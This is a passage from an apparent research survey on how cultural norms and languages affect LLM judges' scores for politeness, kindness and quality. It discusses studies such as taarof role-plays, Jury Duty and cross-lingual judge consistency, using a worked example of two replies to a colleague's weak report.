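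These results are less favourable to modest lies than the older results, but don't refute them. The stories concerned a test score, not a favour to a teacher, and participants had to choose between two people instead of rating each separately. Ma and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison may make honesty stand out more. As with judge models, the format of the question may affect the verdict. All the participants were from China, so the experiment doesn't measure a difference between cultures.

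### Directness in German and English

Reply A raises a more common question than modest lies do, which is how directly one may tell the truth. Juliane House has compared German and English speakers on this for decades, beginning with role-plays in which pairs acted out everyday requests and complaints. To get a window closed, an English speaker would typically ask, "Can you close the window?", while a German speaker was more likely to say something like "You should close the window."

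In several studies, House found that German speakers tended to be more direct and explicit than English speakers, to focus more on content than on the person addressed, and to rely less on ready-made phrases. She did not conclude that Germans are less polite. A German hearer expects this directness and has no reason to take offence. An English rater might give reply A a 2 for kindness because it leaves out the usual softening phrases, while a German rater might notice no omission and give it a 3 or a 4. Both scores would be consistent with the rubric, which requires a reply to be considerate but doesn't specify how.

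House called these differences tendencies, and much of the evidence comes from role-plays recorded decades ago, so it may not describe younger speakers today. In a larger project that she ran with Shoshana Blum-Kulka and Gabriele Kasper, published in 1989, students completed written dialogues in several languages. Speakers of Argentinian Spanish made direct requests most often, followed by speakers of Hebrew. Australian English speakers made them least often, and speakers of German and Canadian French came in between. In every group, though, people most commonly asked with a conventional indirect form such as "Could you…?"

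### What counts as saying enough

Candour also depends on how much a listener expects to hear. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that conversation rests on cooperation and set out four groups of maxims. Speakers should tell the truth (quality), give as much information as the conversation requires and no more (quantity), stay relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). Listeners use these expectations to infer what a speaker leaves unsaid. If the senior colleague says only that the weak report has a readable font, the junior one will probably infer that the rest is bad.

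The anthropologist Elinor Ochs Keenan questioned in 1976 whether everyone expects speakers to be informative. In the village she studied in Madagascar, someone who asked where a person's mother was might hear that she was "either in the house or at the market". By Grice's reasoning, the listener should infer that the speaker doesn't know which. The villagers didn't infer this, because they didn't expect people to share information readily. News was scarce and having it brought some prestige, and speakers could be blamed if a definite statement caused trouble.

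One can answer that the villagers were still reasoning as Grice described, but with different knowledge of what speakers usually disclose. Keenan's own findings are consistent with this reply. She observed that villagers answered fully when the information was unimportant or easy for anyone to obtain, and she suggested using the maxims to compare where communities relax them. Grice's account of how listeners draw inferences would then still hold, but there would be no single standard of candour, since an answer that withholds something in one place may be all that anyone expects in another.

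Anna Wierzbicka went further, arguing that linguists had mistaken the values of English speakers, such as not imposing on others, for principles of human conversation. A Polish host may say "Please! Sit! Sit!" and mean it warmly, while an English host would more often ask whether the guest would like to sit down, which leaves the guest free to refuse. Yueguo Gu made a similar point in 1990 about Chinese hosts, who may repeat an invitation after a guest declines it and not seem to be imposing. A kindness rubric that rewards "leaving the other person a choice" would give the Polish and Chinese hosts lower scores for their hospitality.

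AI evaluations already use Grice's maxims as criteria. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model judge whether chatbots' answers followed each maxim. The questions came from online communities connected with seven countries, including India, Korea and Turkey. Two people checked 150 of the judge's decisions for each maxim. They accepted 94% and 92% of the decisions about quality, but only 51% and 73% of those about relation. The checkers assessed whether the labels were right, not whether readers in the seven countries would have wanted a different kind of answer, so these results don't show cultural bias. Pawar and colleagues cite Keenan and Wierzbicka as evidence that following a maxim depends on shared assumptions.

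### A country is not one norm

Responses from Ma and colleagues' first group of adults show how crude a national standard can be. Only 37% expected the truth-teller to be better liked, so 63% expected the modest liar to be. A judge that applied "the Chinese norm" to everyone would have contradicted more than a third of them. The group was almost evenly split on who deserved more praise.

Some of this variation follows age, family and place. Fu, Brunet and colleagues (2010) compared how Chinese children rated a character's answers when a teacher asked about the character's good deed in private and in front of the class. Rural children, and children with at least one parent outside the professions, rated the truthful answer lower when the character gave it in public. Children whose parents held more collectivist values rated modest lies more highly. *Development and Validation of the Chinese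 Modesty Scale (CMS)*, based on 1,068 Chinese people aged 20 to 53, found that working people valued modesty for its own sake more than students did. Adult studies usually recruit university students, so they may understate how much other adults value modesty. *Behavioral manifestations of modesty*, which compared modest behaviour in Chinese and Canadian cultures, treats even Hong Kong and Shanghai as culturally different regions.

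Migration also shifts the standard. Fu and Lee describe a study of children of Chinese descent in Canada. Those born there judged lies told out of modesty much as white Canadian children did, while those who had arrived as teenagers judged them much as children in China did. Among those who had moved earlier in childhood, the resemblance to children in China was weaker the younger they were when they arrived. Ancestry alone was therefore a poor guide to a child's standard.

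One group's manners may also be treated as the norm for a whole country. Rudick and Dick McGeough (2019), in *Toward a Performative Understanding of Politeness*, argue that communication scholars have neglected how politeness helps create identity, culture and power. For example, if managers decide what sounds professional, a rubric based on an office's accepted style will favour people who already talk like managers.

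Other standards vary much less. Chinese and Canadian children agreed about the good deeds and about lying to cover up a bad one. In Ma and colleagues' study, 99% of children and 88% of adults thought that a truthful pupil deserved more praise than one who lied to look better, as one would expect in most places. Some differences that researchers expect don't appear. *Cultural Differences in Children's White Lie-Telling Behaviour*, a thesis on Canadian children aged 4 and 5, found no difference in how often those from English-speaking, Chinese and Russian backgrounds told polite white lies. But most children don't recognise modesty as a norm until they are about 8, and these children were all growing up in Canada.

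A rubric writer can be fairly confident that raters from many communities will object to contempt or to a lie that shifts blame. The writer has less reason to be confident about how they will judge praise, hedging, insistence and taking credit, because the same words can be considerate in one community and inconsiderate in another.

### Who is speaking, where, and to whom

A person rating the two replies to the weak report needs to know the relationship between the colleagues. Under the formula for face, criticism of a superior carries far more weight than criticism of a subordinate, so who is criticising whom can change which reply seems considerate. In the scenario, a senior colleague is addressing a junior one, but it is unclear whether they have worked together for years or met that morning.

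Xu, Luo and colleagues (2009) gave Chinese children and college students stories in which the speaker meant either to help or to harm the listener, in a setting that called for either accuracy or politeness. Both the intention and the setting influenced what participants called a lie. English speakers also soften bad news according to their goals. Zhao and Hawkins used an earlier experiment in which people gave feedback on a performance that deserved no hearts out of three. People who wanted to be both kind and informative preferred to say that it "wasn't terrible", while those who only wanted to inform often said that it "was bad". When Zhao and Hawkins gave language models the same choices, the models sometimes kept the softer wording even when the only goal was to inform.

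The rater also needs to know what the people involved expect. Suppose the scenario adds that the two colleagues have worked together for two years and are alone, and that the report goes to a client tomorrow. The deadline makes reply A's bluntness easier to see as help. If the client is in the room instead, reply A embarrasses the junior colleague in front of an outsider. Reply B avoids that, and the junior colleague still learns that something is wrong if the office understands "worth another look" as a serious criticism. But a client who doesn't know the office's conventions may leave thinking that the report is nearly finished.

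## Whether judges default to one culture's norms

Scenarios like the one about the weak report seldom specify the office's norms. If the rubric asks for a "considerate" reply and nobody tells the judge model where the colleagues work, it has to apply some culture's politeness norm. Many researchers suspect it will apply a Western one.

*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) defines Western bias as a systematic tendency to fall back on Western values, norms and practices, even when a prompt names no culture or names a non-Western one. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that training text comes disproportionately from English-speaking and Western sources, and adds that models' interpretations of emotion are consistently closest to those of WEIRD populations (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

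Those claims are about models' own writing and values. The corresponding claim about judges is that they score text that fits Western norms above equally good text that doesn't. *BiasScope* (2026), a method for automatically finding judges' biases, includes this claim in its starting list, but as an assumption rather than a measured result. As with post-training personas, evidence about models' own values can make the claim about judges more plausible but can't establish it.

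### Models on the map of values

Much of the evidence comes from giving models questionnaires written for people. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as trust in people, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. They placed the answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which arranges countries along two axes, from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular values.

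Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all fell in its self-expressive half, close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, as earlier GPT models had. Four of the ten were from Chinese developers, so the general lean doesn't seem to depend on where a developer is based.

A model's exact position is much less certain. Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise in each model's answer to a question with the differences between models:

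noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between reruns + variation between wordings) / variation between models

For 49 of 117 pairings of a model with a question, the ratio was above 1, meaning that the model's answer varied more with chance and wording than the models differed from each other. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. It is reasonable to say that these models leaned towards self-expression, but not that one of them "has Swedish values".

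Even a reliable position on the map would be weak evidence of a model's manners. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) points out that a model could endorse strong hierarchy in a questionnaire and still write a blunt workplace email. Similarly, we can't infer from a judge's opinion about abortion whether it considers "worth another look" kind.

Naming a culture in the prompt helps to some extent. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that generic prompts produced a single Western-leaning profile, while naming a country moved the answers towards that country's. But some prompts that improved the average match made it worse for particular countries or regions.

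### What models think other societies find acceptable

Everyday behaviour has more to do with kindness and respect than questions about God or abortion do. An earlier study found that models estimated everyday American norms more accurately than most of its American participants did. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) examines whether models can also accurately estimate how such norms differ between societies.

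The study used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. Each scenario paired one of 15 behaviours, such as flirting, talking or reading a newspaper, with one of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then estimated each society's average rating on the same scale, from −2.5 to 2.5.

For each scenario, the researchers correlated each model's estimates with the survey averages across societies. The mean correlation was lowest for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.23) and highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.33). At a correlation of 0.3, the estimates account for about 9% of the variation between societies. The correlations were much higher for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about differences in what is considered vulgar. The survey did not include ordinary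 criticism at work, but if that is right, models may also be poor at estimating how communities differ over it, because such criticism is rarely vulgar.

The models also made societies look too similar. The spread of each model's estimates across societies was only 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. If two societies' ratings of a behaviour differed by a full point, a model that got the direction right would typically put them less than half a point apart. Within a single society, however, the models spread their ratings of different scenarios more widely than people did, so they weren't compressing their ratings in general. A judge with the same weakness would adjust its score too little when told that the office was in another country, and would sometimes adjust it in the wrong direction.

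The researchers also asked for ratings without naming a society. Three models gave ratings closest to the ones they had given for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. This is fairly direct evidence of an American default. But when Eriksson and colleagues compared the same ratings with what people in each society had said, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest of 90. The models' default resembled their own ratings for the United States, but it was not especially close to the answers of the Americans surveyed.

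On average, about 70% of each society's respondents were students, and the samples were not nationally representative. But the students' averages were almost identical to the full samples', and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates. A more important limitation for virtue ratings is that the models were mostly predicting other people's opinions. A judge that predicts these badly might still rate virtue well if its rubric explained the local norm.

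### A taxi driver who declines the fare

At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver tells the passenger, "Be my guest this time." A passenger who doesn't know the custom might thank the driver and get out. An Iranian would recognise the offer as taarof, a system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they don't expect others to accept, refuse things they want and play down compliments. The passenger is supposed to insist on paying.

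In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) wrote and adapted 450 role-play scenarios of this kind, which native speakers reviewed. About 70% of the scenarios called for taarof. In the rest, it would have been out of place. For example, when an employee offers the head of a company a traditional tea, refusing it could seem disrespectful.

Replies from five models, all since replaced, met Persian expectations in 34% to 42% of the scenarios that called for taarof and 76% to 93% of the others. Human participants answered a sample of 30 scenarios. In those that called for taarof, native Persian speakers met expectations 81.8% of the time, people who grew up with Persian as a heritage language 60.0%, and non-Iranians 42.3%, about the same as the best models.

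These figures describe writing, but the study also compared two ways of rating the replies. Polite Guard, a standard politeness classifier, labelled 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. At least about 43% of the replies were therefore labelled polite despite breaking the Persian norm. Typical failures were accepting an offer at once or making a direct request.

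Polite Guard sorts text into four fixed classes and doesn't follow a rubric, so it isn't a general judge model. For the main results, Gohari Sadr and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and gave it the scenario, the reply and a description of the expected behaviour, such as declining an offer before accepting it. GPT-4 agreed with human labels on 94% of 50 samples. *VideoNorms* (2025) reports similar agreement for a GPT-5 judge that compared descriptions of social norms with reference answers. Expert reviewers marked 5 of its 100 gradings for the United States and 6 of its 100 for China as wrong.

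The contrast suggests that a judge can apply an unfamiliar norm once it is written down, but has difficulty identifying or choosing the norm itself. If so, cultural bias would come mostly from judges filling gaps in the rubric, and a better rubric could correct much of it.

But the two results can't be compared directly. They come from different systems, and one is the share of replies that passed while the other is agreement with human labels. Isolating the effect of the description would require having GPT-4 score the same replies for politeness with and without it. The Polite Guard result also doesn't show that the classifier's standard is Western. The classifier missed a Persian norm, but people in many parts of the world would consider it polite to thank a driver for a free ride.

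Each scenario in the study normally included a statement that it took place in Iran. When the researchers removed this statement, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 hardly changed, so these models had apparently made little use of the setting. Yet the models had at least some of the relevant knowledge, since Llama 3's accuracy on scenarios that called for taarof rose from 37.2% to 57.6% after it was given 12 examples, and all five models did better when the prompts were in Persian. If a judge also makes little use of the setting, adding "the office is in Tehran" to the weak report may not be enough.

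### What local readers notice and judges miss

*JuICE* (2026) tested judges that received no description of the local norm. Its dataset contains 1,050 responses to everyday requests, such as writing a story or giving advice, for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Native speakers and two models marked cultural and linguistic errors, and 7,470 errors remained after native speakers checked them. For example, one story set in Indonesia used the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

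Ten judge models then tried to find the errors. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 score of 0.51. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had originally found. The six best judges caught 38% to 69% of factual mistakes about a culture, but only 25% to 55% of errors of connotation, such as the jasmine example, and 19% to 31% of cases where the response left out essential cultural context.

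Errors of connotation and omission matter most for ratings of virtue. A response with no false statements can still seem cold if it leaves out something local readers expect, such as a greeting or an offer of help. Explaining the types of error to one judge, Gemma-4-31B, and giving it examples improved its F1 score only from 0.43 to 0.44. It found more of the subtle errors but also raised more false alarms. The benchmark kept an error only if all the human checkers agreed, so some of these false alarms may have been real errors that one checker didn't recognise.

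These results show that judges lack local knowledge, but they don't show that judges apply American norms instead. Native speakers also confirmed 661 errors in the responses written for American readers, and about half of these depended on interpretation. *JuICE* warns against using its country scores to compare how well judges understand each culture, because the errors differed in kind and difficulty.

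*SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026) came closer to testing virtue. Three models replied in English and Ukrainian to 500 messages from people under stress, such as those displaced by war. A jury of GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored the replies from 1 to 5 for empathy, natural language and cultural grounding (how well a reply took account of the person's language and background). A native Ukrainian speaker scored 300 of the 3,000 replies on the same scales.

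The jury's scores barely tracked the human rater's. The correlation was 0.198 for empathy and 0.149 for naturalness. For cultural grounding it was −0.095, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The averages for cultural grounding show how far the two diverged:

| Model that wrote the replies | Human rater, English | Human rater, Ukrainian | Jury, English | Jury, Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
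| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.54 | 3.74 | 2.77 | 3.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.70 | 2.50 | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.26 | 2.16 | 2.74 | 3.31 |

The human rater's scores for Gemini and Llama fell sharply in Ukrainian, while the jury's scores rose. Chorna noticed clichés and stiff, translated phrases in the two models' Ukrainian replies, and suggests that the jury rewarded grammar and structure instead of natural expression. The jury may also have given credit for cultural grounding just because a reply was in Ukrainian.

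The jury raised the scores of the Ukrainian replies, so it probably doesn't dislike everything non-Western. It could still judge comfort by an English standard and accept a literal translation of an English phrase as good Ukrainian, but the study didn't test this. The study also had only one human rater, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement reflects that person's taste. The low correlation for empathy might have been higher against the average of several Ukrainian raters.

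### Judges that sided with Chinese raters

The main evidence against a simple Western default comes from models that judge images. For *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a set of 626 generated pictures of food, clothing and architecture. Each picture with an American subject had a Chinese counterpart, and both came with the same question, to be answered with a rating from 1 to 5. One cultural difference the researchers had in mind was that Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China associate it with fresh, reliable meals.

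Five American and five Chinese annotators rated every picture. Agreement within each group was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. There was almost no agreement between the groups (a correlation of −0.12), and their average ratings of the same picture differed by 1.77 points. Both groups agreed about which culture each picture showed, so their disagreement was about how to evaluate it.

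Three American judges (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three Chinese ones (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash) then rated the pictures. The table shows how far their scores were, on average, from each reference pool.

| Pictures | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American subjects | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese subjects | 1.83 | 0.94 |

Across all the pictures, the judges' scores were about a third of a point closer to the Chinese raters' scores than to the American raters'. Much of this difference, which looks like the opposite of a Western default, arises because the judges seldom gave low scores. Depending on the judge, only 6% to 16% of ratings were a 1 or a 2. On the 213 pictures that American raters scored 2 or lower, the judges gave scores that low only 10% to 24% of the time.

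Lee and colleagues call this a calibration failure. Suppose that American raters give a picture 1.5, Chinese raters give it 4, and a judge that avoids low scores gives it 3. The judge misses the American rating by 1.5 points and the Chinese rating by 1, so it appears to lean towards China. If the ratings were swapped, the same 3 would make it appear to lean towards America. The judge's scores are closer to those of the more permissive group, which was the Chinese group for most of the disputed pictures in this set.

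The judges very slightly preferred the American pictures, rating them 0.16 points higher than the Chinese ones on average. American raters put them 2.20 points higher, and Chinese raters 0.85 points lower. The judges therefore favored the same set as the American raters, but by so little that the gap in their ratings was closer to the Chinese raters'.

The same thing could happen with the weak report. Suppose English raters give the blunt reply A a 2 for kindness and German raters give it a 4. A judge that never scores below 3 can't match the English raters, even if it has learned their norms, and it will often match the Germans. Anyone who compared its scores with both groups' would conclude that it follows German norms, even if the match came only from its lack of low scores.

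### What personas and examples leave behind

Lee and colleagues argue that the judges also have an orientation failure: they default to one culture's norm, and their avoidance of low scores doesn't fully explain it. They placed the judges' ratings on a scale from −1, for the Chinese consensus, to +1, for the American one. For the Chinese pictures, the ratings averaged −0.35 across all the original prompts. When the prompt told the judges to answer as a typical American, the average moved to −0.20. Only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint, reaching +0.13.

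Showing the judges example ratings moved their average further towards the Chinese consensus, to between −0.40 and −0.44. Before rating a new picture, each judge saw five rated pictures, one for every score from 1 to 5. The judges then gave more 5s but no more low scores. The results were almost the same whether the example ratings came from American or Chinese annotators, so American examples did not teach the judges American taste.

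The case for a separate orientation failure is weaker than for the calibration failure. The researchers treat the lean toward Chinese raters that remains under the American persona as a sign of orientation, but the persona only partly restored the use of low scores. On pictures that American raters scored 2 or lower, judges given even the strongest American persona scored that low only 22% to 27% of the time. Some of the remaining lean, perhaps a lot of it, may therefore still come from avoiding low scores. A cleaner test would use many pictures that the Chinese raters scored lower than the American raters did. If the judges still sided with the Chinese raters there, leniency couldn't be the reason.

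The developer's country made little difference. Given the same picture and prompt, American-built judges leaned towards the Chinese raters about 0.10 points less than Chinese-built judges did, whereas changing the persona moved scores by around half a point. Both groups of judges leaned towards the Chinese raters on Chinese pictures. The developer's country may matter in other ways. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that a reward model built on Qwen was most consistent across languages when prompted in Chinese, while two built on Llama and Gemma were most consistent when prompted in English.

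*Jury Duty* is about pictures, and a judge that avoids calling food unappealing may still call a colleague unkind. The ten annotators were all between 24 and 30 and familiar with both cultures, so they can't represent either country. The researchers found a weaker version of the same pattern when they repeated the test with 30 pairs of real photographs, so generated images probably didn't cause it. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each reference pool separately.

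Some evidence suggests that judges of text also compress their scores. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B rated replies on qualities such as deference to authority and family orientation. Its scores stayed so close to neutral that the researchers left them out of the detailed analysis and relied on another judge. This clustering differs from avoiding low scores, but it too can make a judge look closer to whichever group gives moderate ratings.

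### Too generous to one community, too harsh to another

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found a very irregular pattern in judges' errors, whereas a cultural lean shared by all judges should produce a fairly regular one. In the study, 19 people from five African communities rated AI-generated illustrated stories about living with diabetes, scoring from 0 to 100 how well each story fitted the community. Five judge models applied the same rubric.

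Local raters gave stories about the Xichangana community in Mozambique an average score of 24.5, while the judges scored them in the 60s, 35 to 45 points too high. For stories about the Kikuyu of central Kenya, two judges, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, gave scores 14 to 16 points too low. GPT-5.5 erred in opposite directions for the two communities, so neither a constant level of severity nor a general dislike of African settings can explain its errors.

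The judges' ability to tell better stories from worse ones also varied by culture. Their scores correlated with local ratings at 0.82 to 0.89 for stories about the Luo of western Kenya, but only 0.26 to 0.40 for stories about the AmaXhosa of South Africa. Luo culture is no more Western than AmaXhosa culture, so distance from the West doesn't explain this difference well either.

Some of the local raters' objections concerned respect. One Xichangana participant complained that a character wore a hat to a hospital consultation, which people there consider disrespectful. Another noticed that the Portuguese used the gerund as Brazilians typically do. A judge model that applied the norms of standard Portuguese and no rule about hats would find few faults, which could help explain the high scores. However, local raters differed considerably over individual Xichangana stories, partly because they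 gave nearly all of them low scores. The study also measured cultural fit in general, including food, clothing and clinics, so it is only indirect evidence about ratings of respect.

Judges sometimes rate as local readers do, and share their prejudices. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six models rated Japanese texts by native and non-native writers. They rated the non-native writers lower for competence and warmth, although they weren't told who the writers were. Like human raters, they marked these writers down most for fluency and least for solidarity, the dimension that includes warmth. This is mild evidence against a Western default, but it gives little reason to trust the judges' ratings of warmth, because a learner's grammar doesn't show how warm the learner is.

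### Whether there is one Western norm to default to

A Western default would also require Western raters to share a standard. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) collected 25,042 politeness ratings of emails from 506 people in the United States, who agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.43). Raters over 25 found the same emails more polite than younger raters did, and raters with a degree found them less polite than those with only a high-school education did. Ratings also differed by race.

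Asking a model to rate as a member of one of these groups does not dependably recover the group's standard. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) found that such prompts did not reliably reproduce different groups' ratings of politeness and offensiveness. The models it tested are now very old, but the persona results in *Jury Duty* suggest that the problem persists.

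A Western default could favour either reply to the weak report. Gohari Sadr and colleagues associate the West with directness, which would favour reply A. But English speakers tend to soften criticism more than German speakers do, which would favour reply B. A judge could therefore be applying a Western norm whether it scores A low for kindness (an English norm) or high (a German one). To test a claim about a judge's default, researchers would need to name a narrower group, such as American office workers with degrees, and predict how that group would score the two replies.

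## Why the same reply gets different scores in different languages

Suppose a company translates both replies to the weak report into Korean, and the judge model's kindness score for reply A rises from 2 in English to 3 in Korean. The Korean text may have led the judge to apply a Korean politeness norm. The judge may also interpret Korean less accurately than English, or give higher scores to everything in Korean. Or the translator may have made the reply politer.

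### Four causes and the patterns they leave

Three of these causes lie in the judge, and they tend to produce different patterns of scores across multiple replies. The kindness scores below are invented.

| | Reply A (blunt) | Reply B (softened) | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Korean, different use of the scale | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Korean, weak comprehension | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Korean, different social norm | 4 | 3 | −1 |

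If a judge uses the scale more severely in one language than in another, both scores shift but B's lead stays the same. If the judge understands the language poorly, the scores tend to move closer together, because it can't penalise reply A for bluntness it barely detects. A different norm can reverse the order, for example if plain criticism from a senior colleague counts as making an effort to help a junior one.

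These patterns are only clues, because different causes can produce the same one. A norm of approving all criticism from seniors would raise both scores, and so would a generous use of the scale. If the translator softened reply A, B's lead would also shrink, even if the judge understood everything and applied the same norm in both languages. Only someone who reads both languages can rule out a softened translation.

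### Translation can change the reply

Reply A says the report needs rewriting. A translator who phrases this as a request in Japanese or Korean has to choose a verb form that shows how formal or deferential the speaker is being.

| Japanese | Korean | Likely tone from a senior colleague |
|---|---|---|
| *kakinaoshite* | *dasi sseo* | Casual, which may sound friendly to a close colleague and curt to a new one |
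| *kakinaoshite kudasai* | *dasi sseo juseyo* | Polite and ordinary in an office |
| *kakinaoshite itadakemasu ka* | *dasi sseo jusigesseoyo* | Very polite, which may sound courteous or pointedly distant |

All of these are ways to ask the junior colleague to rewrite the report, and little in the English original indicates which one the translator should choose. If the translator picks the middle form, a Korean reader may find the reply more considerate than an English reader found the original. A judge would then be right to raise the kindness score from 2 to 3. In Reply B, a literal translation of "it might be worth another look" keeps the hedge but may lose the force the phrase has in an English-speaking office.

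Many European languages require a similar choice between a familiar and a formal "you". *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports safety tests that government AI institutes ran on two chatbots in ten languages. One chatbot's refusal in French addresses the user with the familiar *te* in its first sentence and the formal *vous* by the end. A French reader would probably notice the change in tone, but the English translation printed below the refusal doesn't show it. The Farsi translators put the English prompts into formal Farsi, though they note that people may well use informal Farsi with a chatbot, and that the two differ substantially.

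A study that translates replies and then compares their scores for tact is therefore partly testing the translation. This matters less for criteria such as factual accuracy, which most research on multilingual judges has measured.

### How often judges agree with themselves across languages

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five judges the same material in up to 25 languages. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, solving maths problems, translating, summarising and continuing a dialogue. They measured how well each judge's verdicts agreed across languages using Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a separate rater. They report a low average of about 0.3, but the individual results they list average about 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

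These figures make some judges look more erratic than they were. Every answer in the study was a correct reference answer, so a good judge should have accepted nearly all of them, and such lopsided labels depress kappa, as they did for the two judges of respect. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the raw agreement behind each figure:

pₒ = pₑ + κ(1 − pₑ)

For yes-or-no verdicts, pₑ follows from the share of answers that the judge accepted.

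| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Agreement between two languages | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions about a passage | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 64.3% | 0.10 | 59% | 54% |

GPT-3.5's low kappa mostly reflects its lopsided labels, but Llama's inconsistency on maths was real. Llama rejected more than a third of the correct answers, and which ones it rejected depended heavily on the language. A correct maths solution is correct whatever language it is written in, and no social norm is involved, so weak comprehension is the most likely cause.

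Larger versions of the same model were not always more consistent across languages, and Aya Expanse, which its developer trained specifically for many languages, did no better overall than Qwen-2.5. A more detailed rubric did not help GPT-4o either. When GPT-4o had to explain its grades for the passage questions, its kappa was 0.32 with a general rubric and 0.22 with a detailed one. The detailed rubric also produced slightly higher grades, so part of that drop may be the same statistical effect.

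All of these judges are now old. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) tested newer ones on 311 exam questions in 23 languages. For each question, the judge rated one correct option and one wrong option separately as right or wrong. GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as it had in English 97.8% of the time, and its Fleiss' kappa across all the languages was 0.95. Because half the options were right, a lopsided set of labels can't explain the high agreement.

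Smaller models did worse, and they erred in different directions. Qwen3.8-27B matched its English verdicts 85.7% of the time, and the mismatches were mostly correct answers that it had accepted in English but rejected in another language. Jev, a cheap model that outputs the probability of each verdict instead of writing text, matched 93.4% of the time. In languages with little training text, it typically erred by accepting wrong answers that it had rejected in English. On one question in Welsh, Jev accepted a wrong option and Qwen rejected the right one, although both had judged the two options correctly in English. Weak comprehension can make one judge lenient and another strict, so a gap in average scores isn't enough to tell which language a judge understands better.

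### Higher scores in less familiar languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that judges use the scale differently in different languages. The study used requests and replies on chat, reasoning and safety that professionals had translated from English into 22 languages. Four prompted judges scored the replies from 1 to 5, and four reward models scored them without a rubric.

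The prompted judges gave an average score of 3.71 in Hindi, compared with 3.25 in English, 3.24 in Spanish, 3.23 in French and 3.20 in Italian. Zhou and colleagues name Hindi and Hebrew as the most generously scored languages. Hebrew was near the top for the reward models, but its average of 3.44 from the prompted judges ranked seventh, behind Hindi, Greek, Farsi, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese. The reward models scored English lowest. In general, languages with less text on the web got higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81 for the reward models.

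Social norms don't seem to explain this pattern, because Hindi, Greek and Vietnamese speakers share no obvious politeness norm that would make the same answer better. The prompted judges also received their instructions in each target language, so the translated names of the scale levels may have shifted some scores. Translation of the instructions can't explain the reward models' results, because those models received no instructions.

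A judge can shift its scores like this and still rank replies correctly. One item was the question of why free speech leads to hate speech. In both English and Ukrainian, a reward model built on Llama correctly scored the reply that challenged this premise higher than the reply that accepted it. But it gave the worse reply −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. A filter with a single cut-off between those two scores would block the English version and let the Ukrainian one through. The share of replies that passed a common cut-off differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

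The same generosity may have raised the jury's scores for the Ukrainian support messages in Chorna's study. But the chatbots wrote separate replies in each language, so the jury was scoring different texts.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that judges are generous when they are unsure. They modelled each score as

score = merit of the content + β × surprise + language baseline + noise

Surprise measures how improbable the reply's wording is to the base model behind the reward model. Languages with more surprising text got higher average scores (a rank correlation of 0.81). Two of the prompted judges also tended to give higher scores in languages where they were less certain, as measured by how much five repeated judgements differed. But language still helped predict scores after accounting for surprise, and within a single language, more surprising chat replies tended to get lower scores. Uncertainty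 therefore seems to explain only part of the difference between languages, and something else about each language seems to explain the rest.

Subtracting each language's average shift is an easy correction, and it reduced the gaps in pass rates by 61% on average. It can't remove every difference, because 18.8% of the variance in the adjusted scores came from particular replies scoring higher or lower in particular languages. This is an interaction, like the one described earlier between judges and styles. A politeness norm that the judge associates with the language would produce this pattern, but so would a misunderstood sentence or an uneven translation.

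### Translating the instructions

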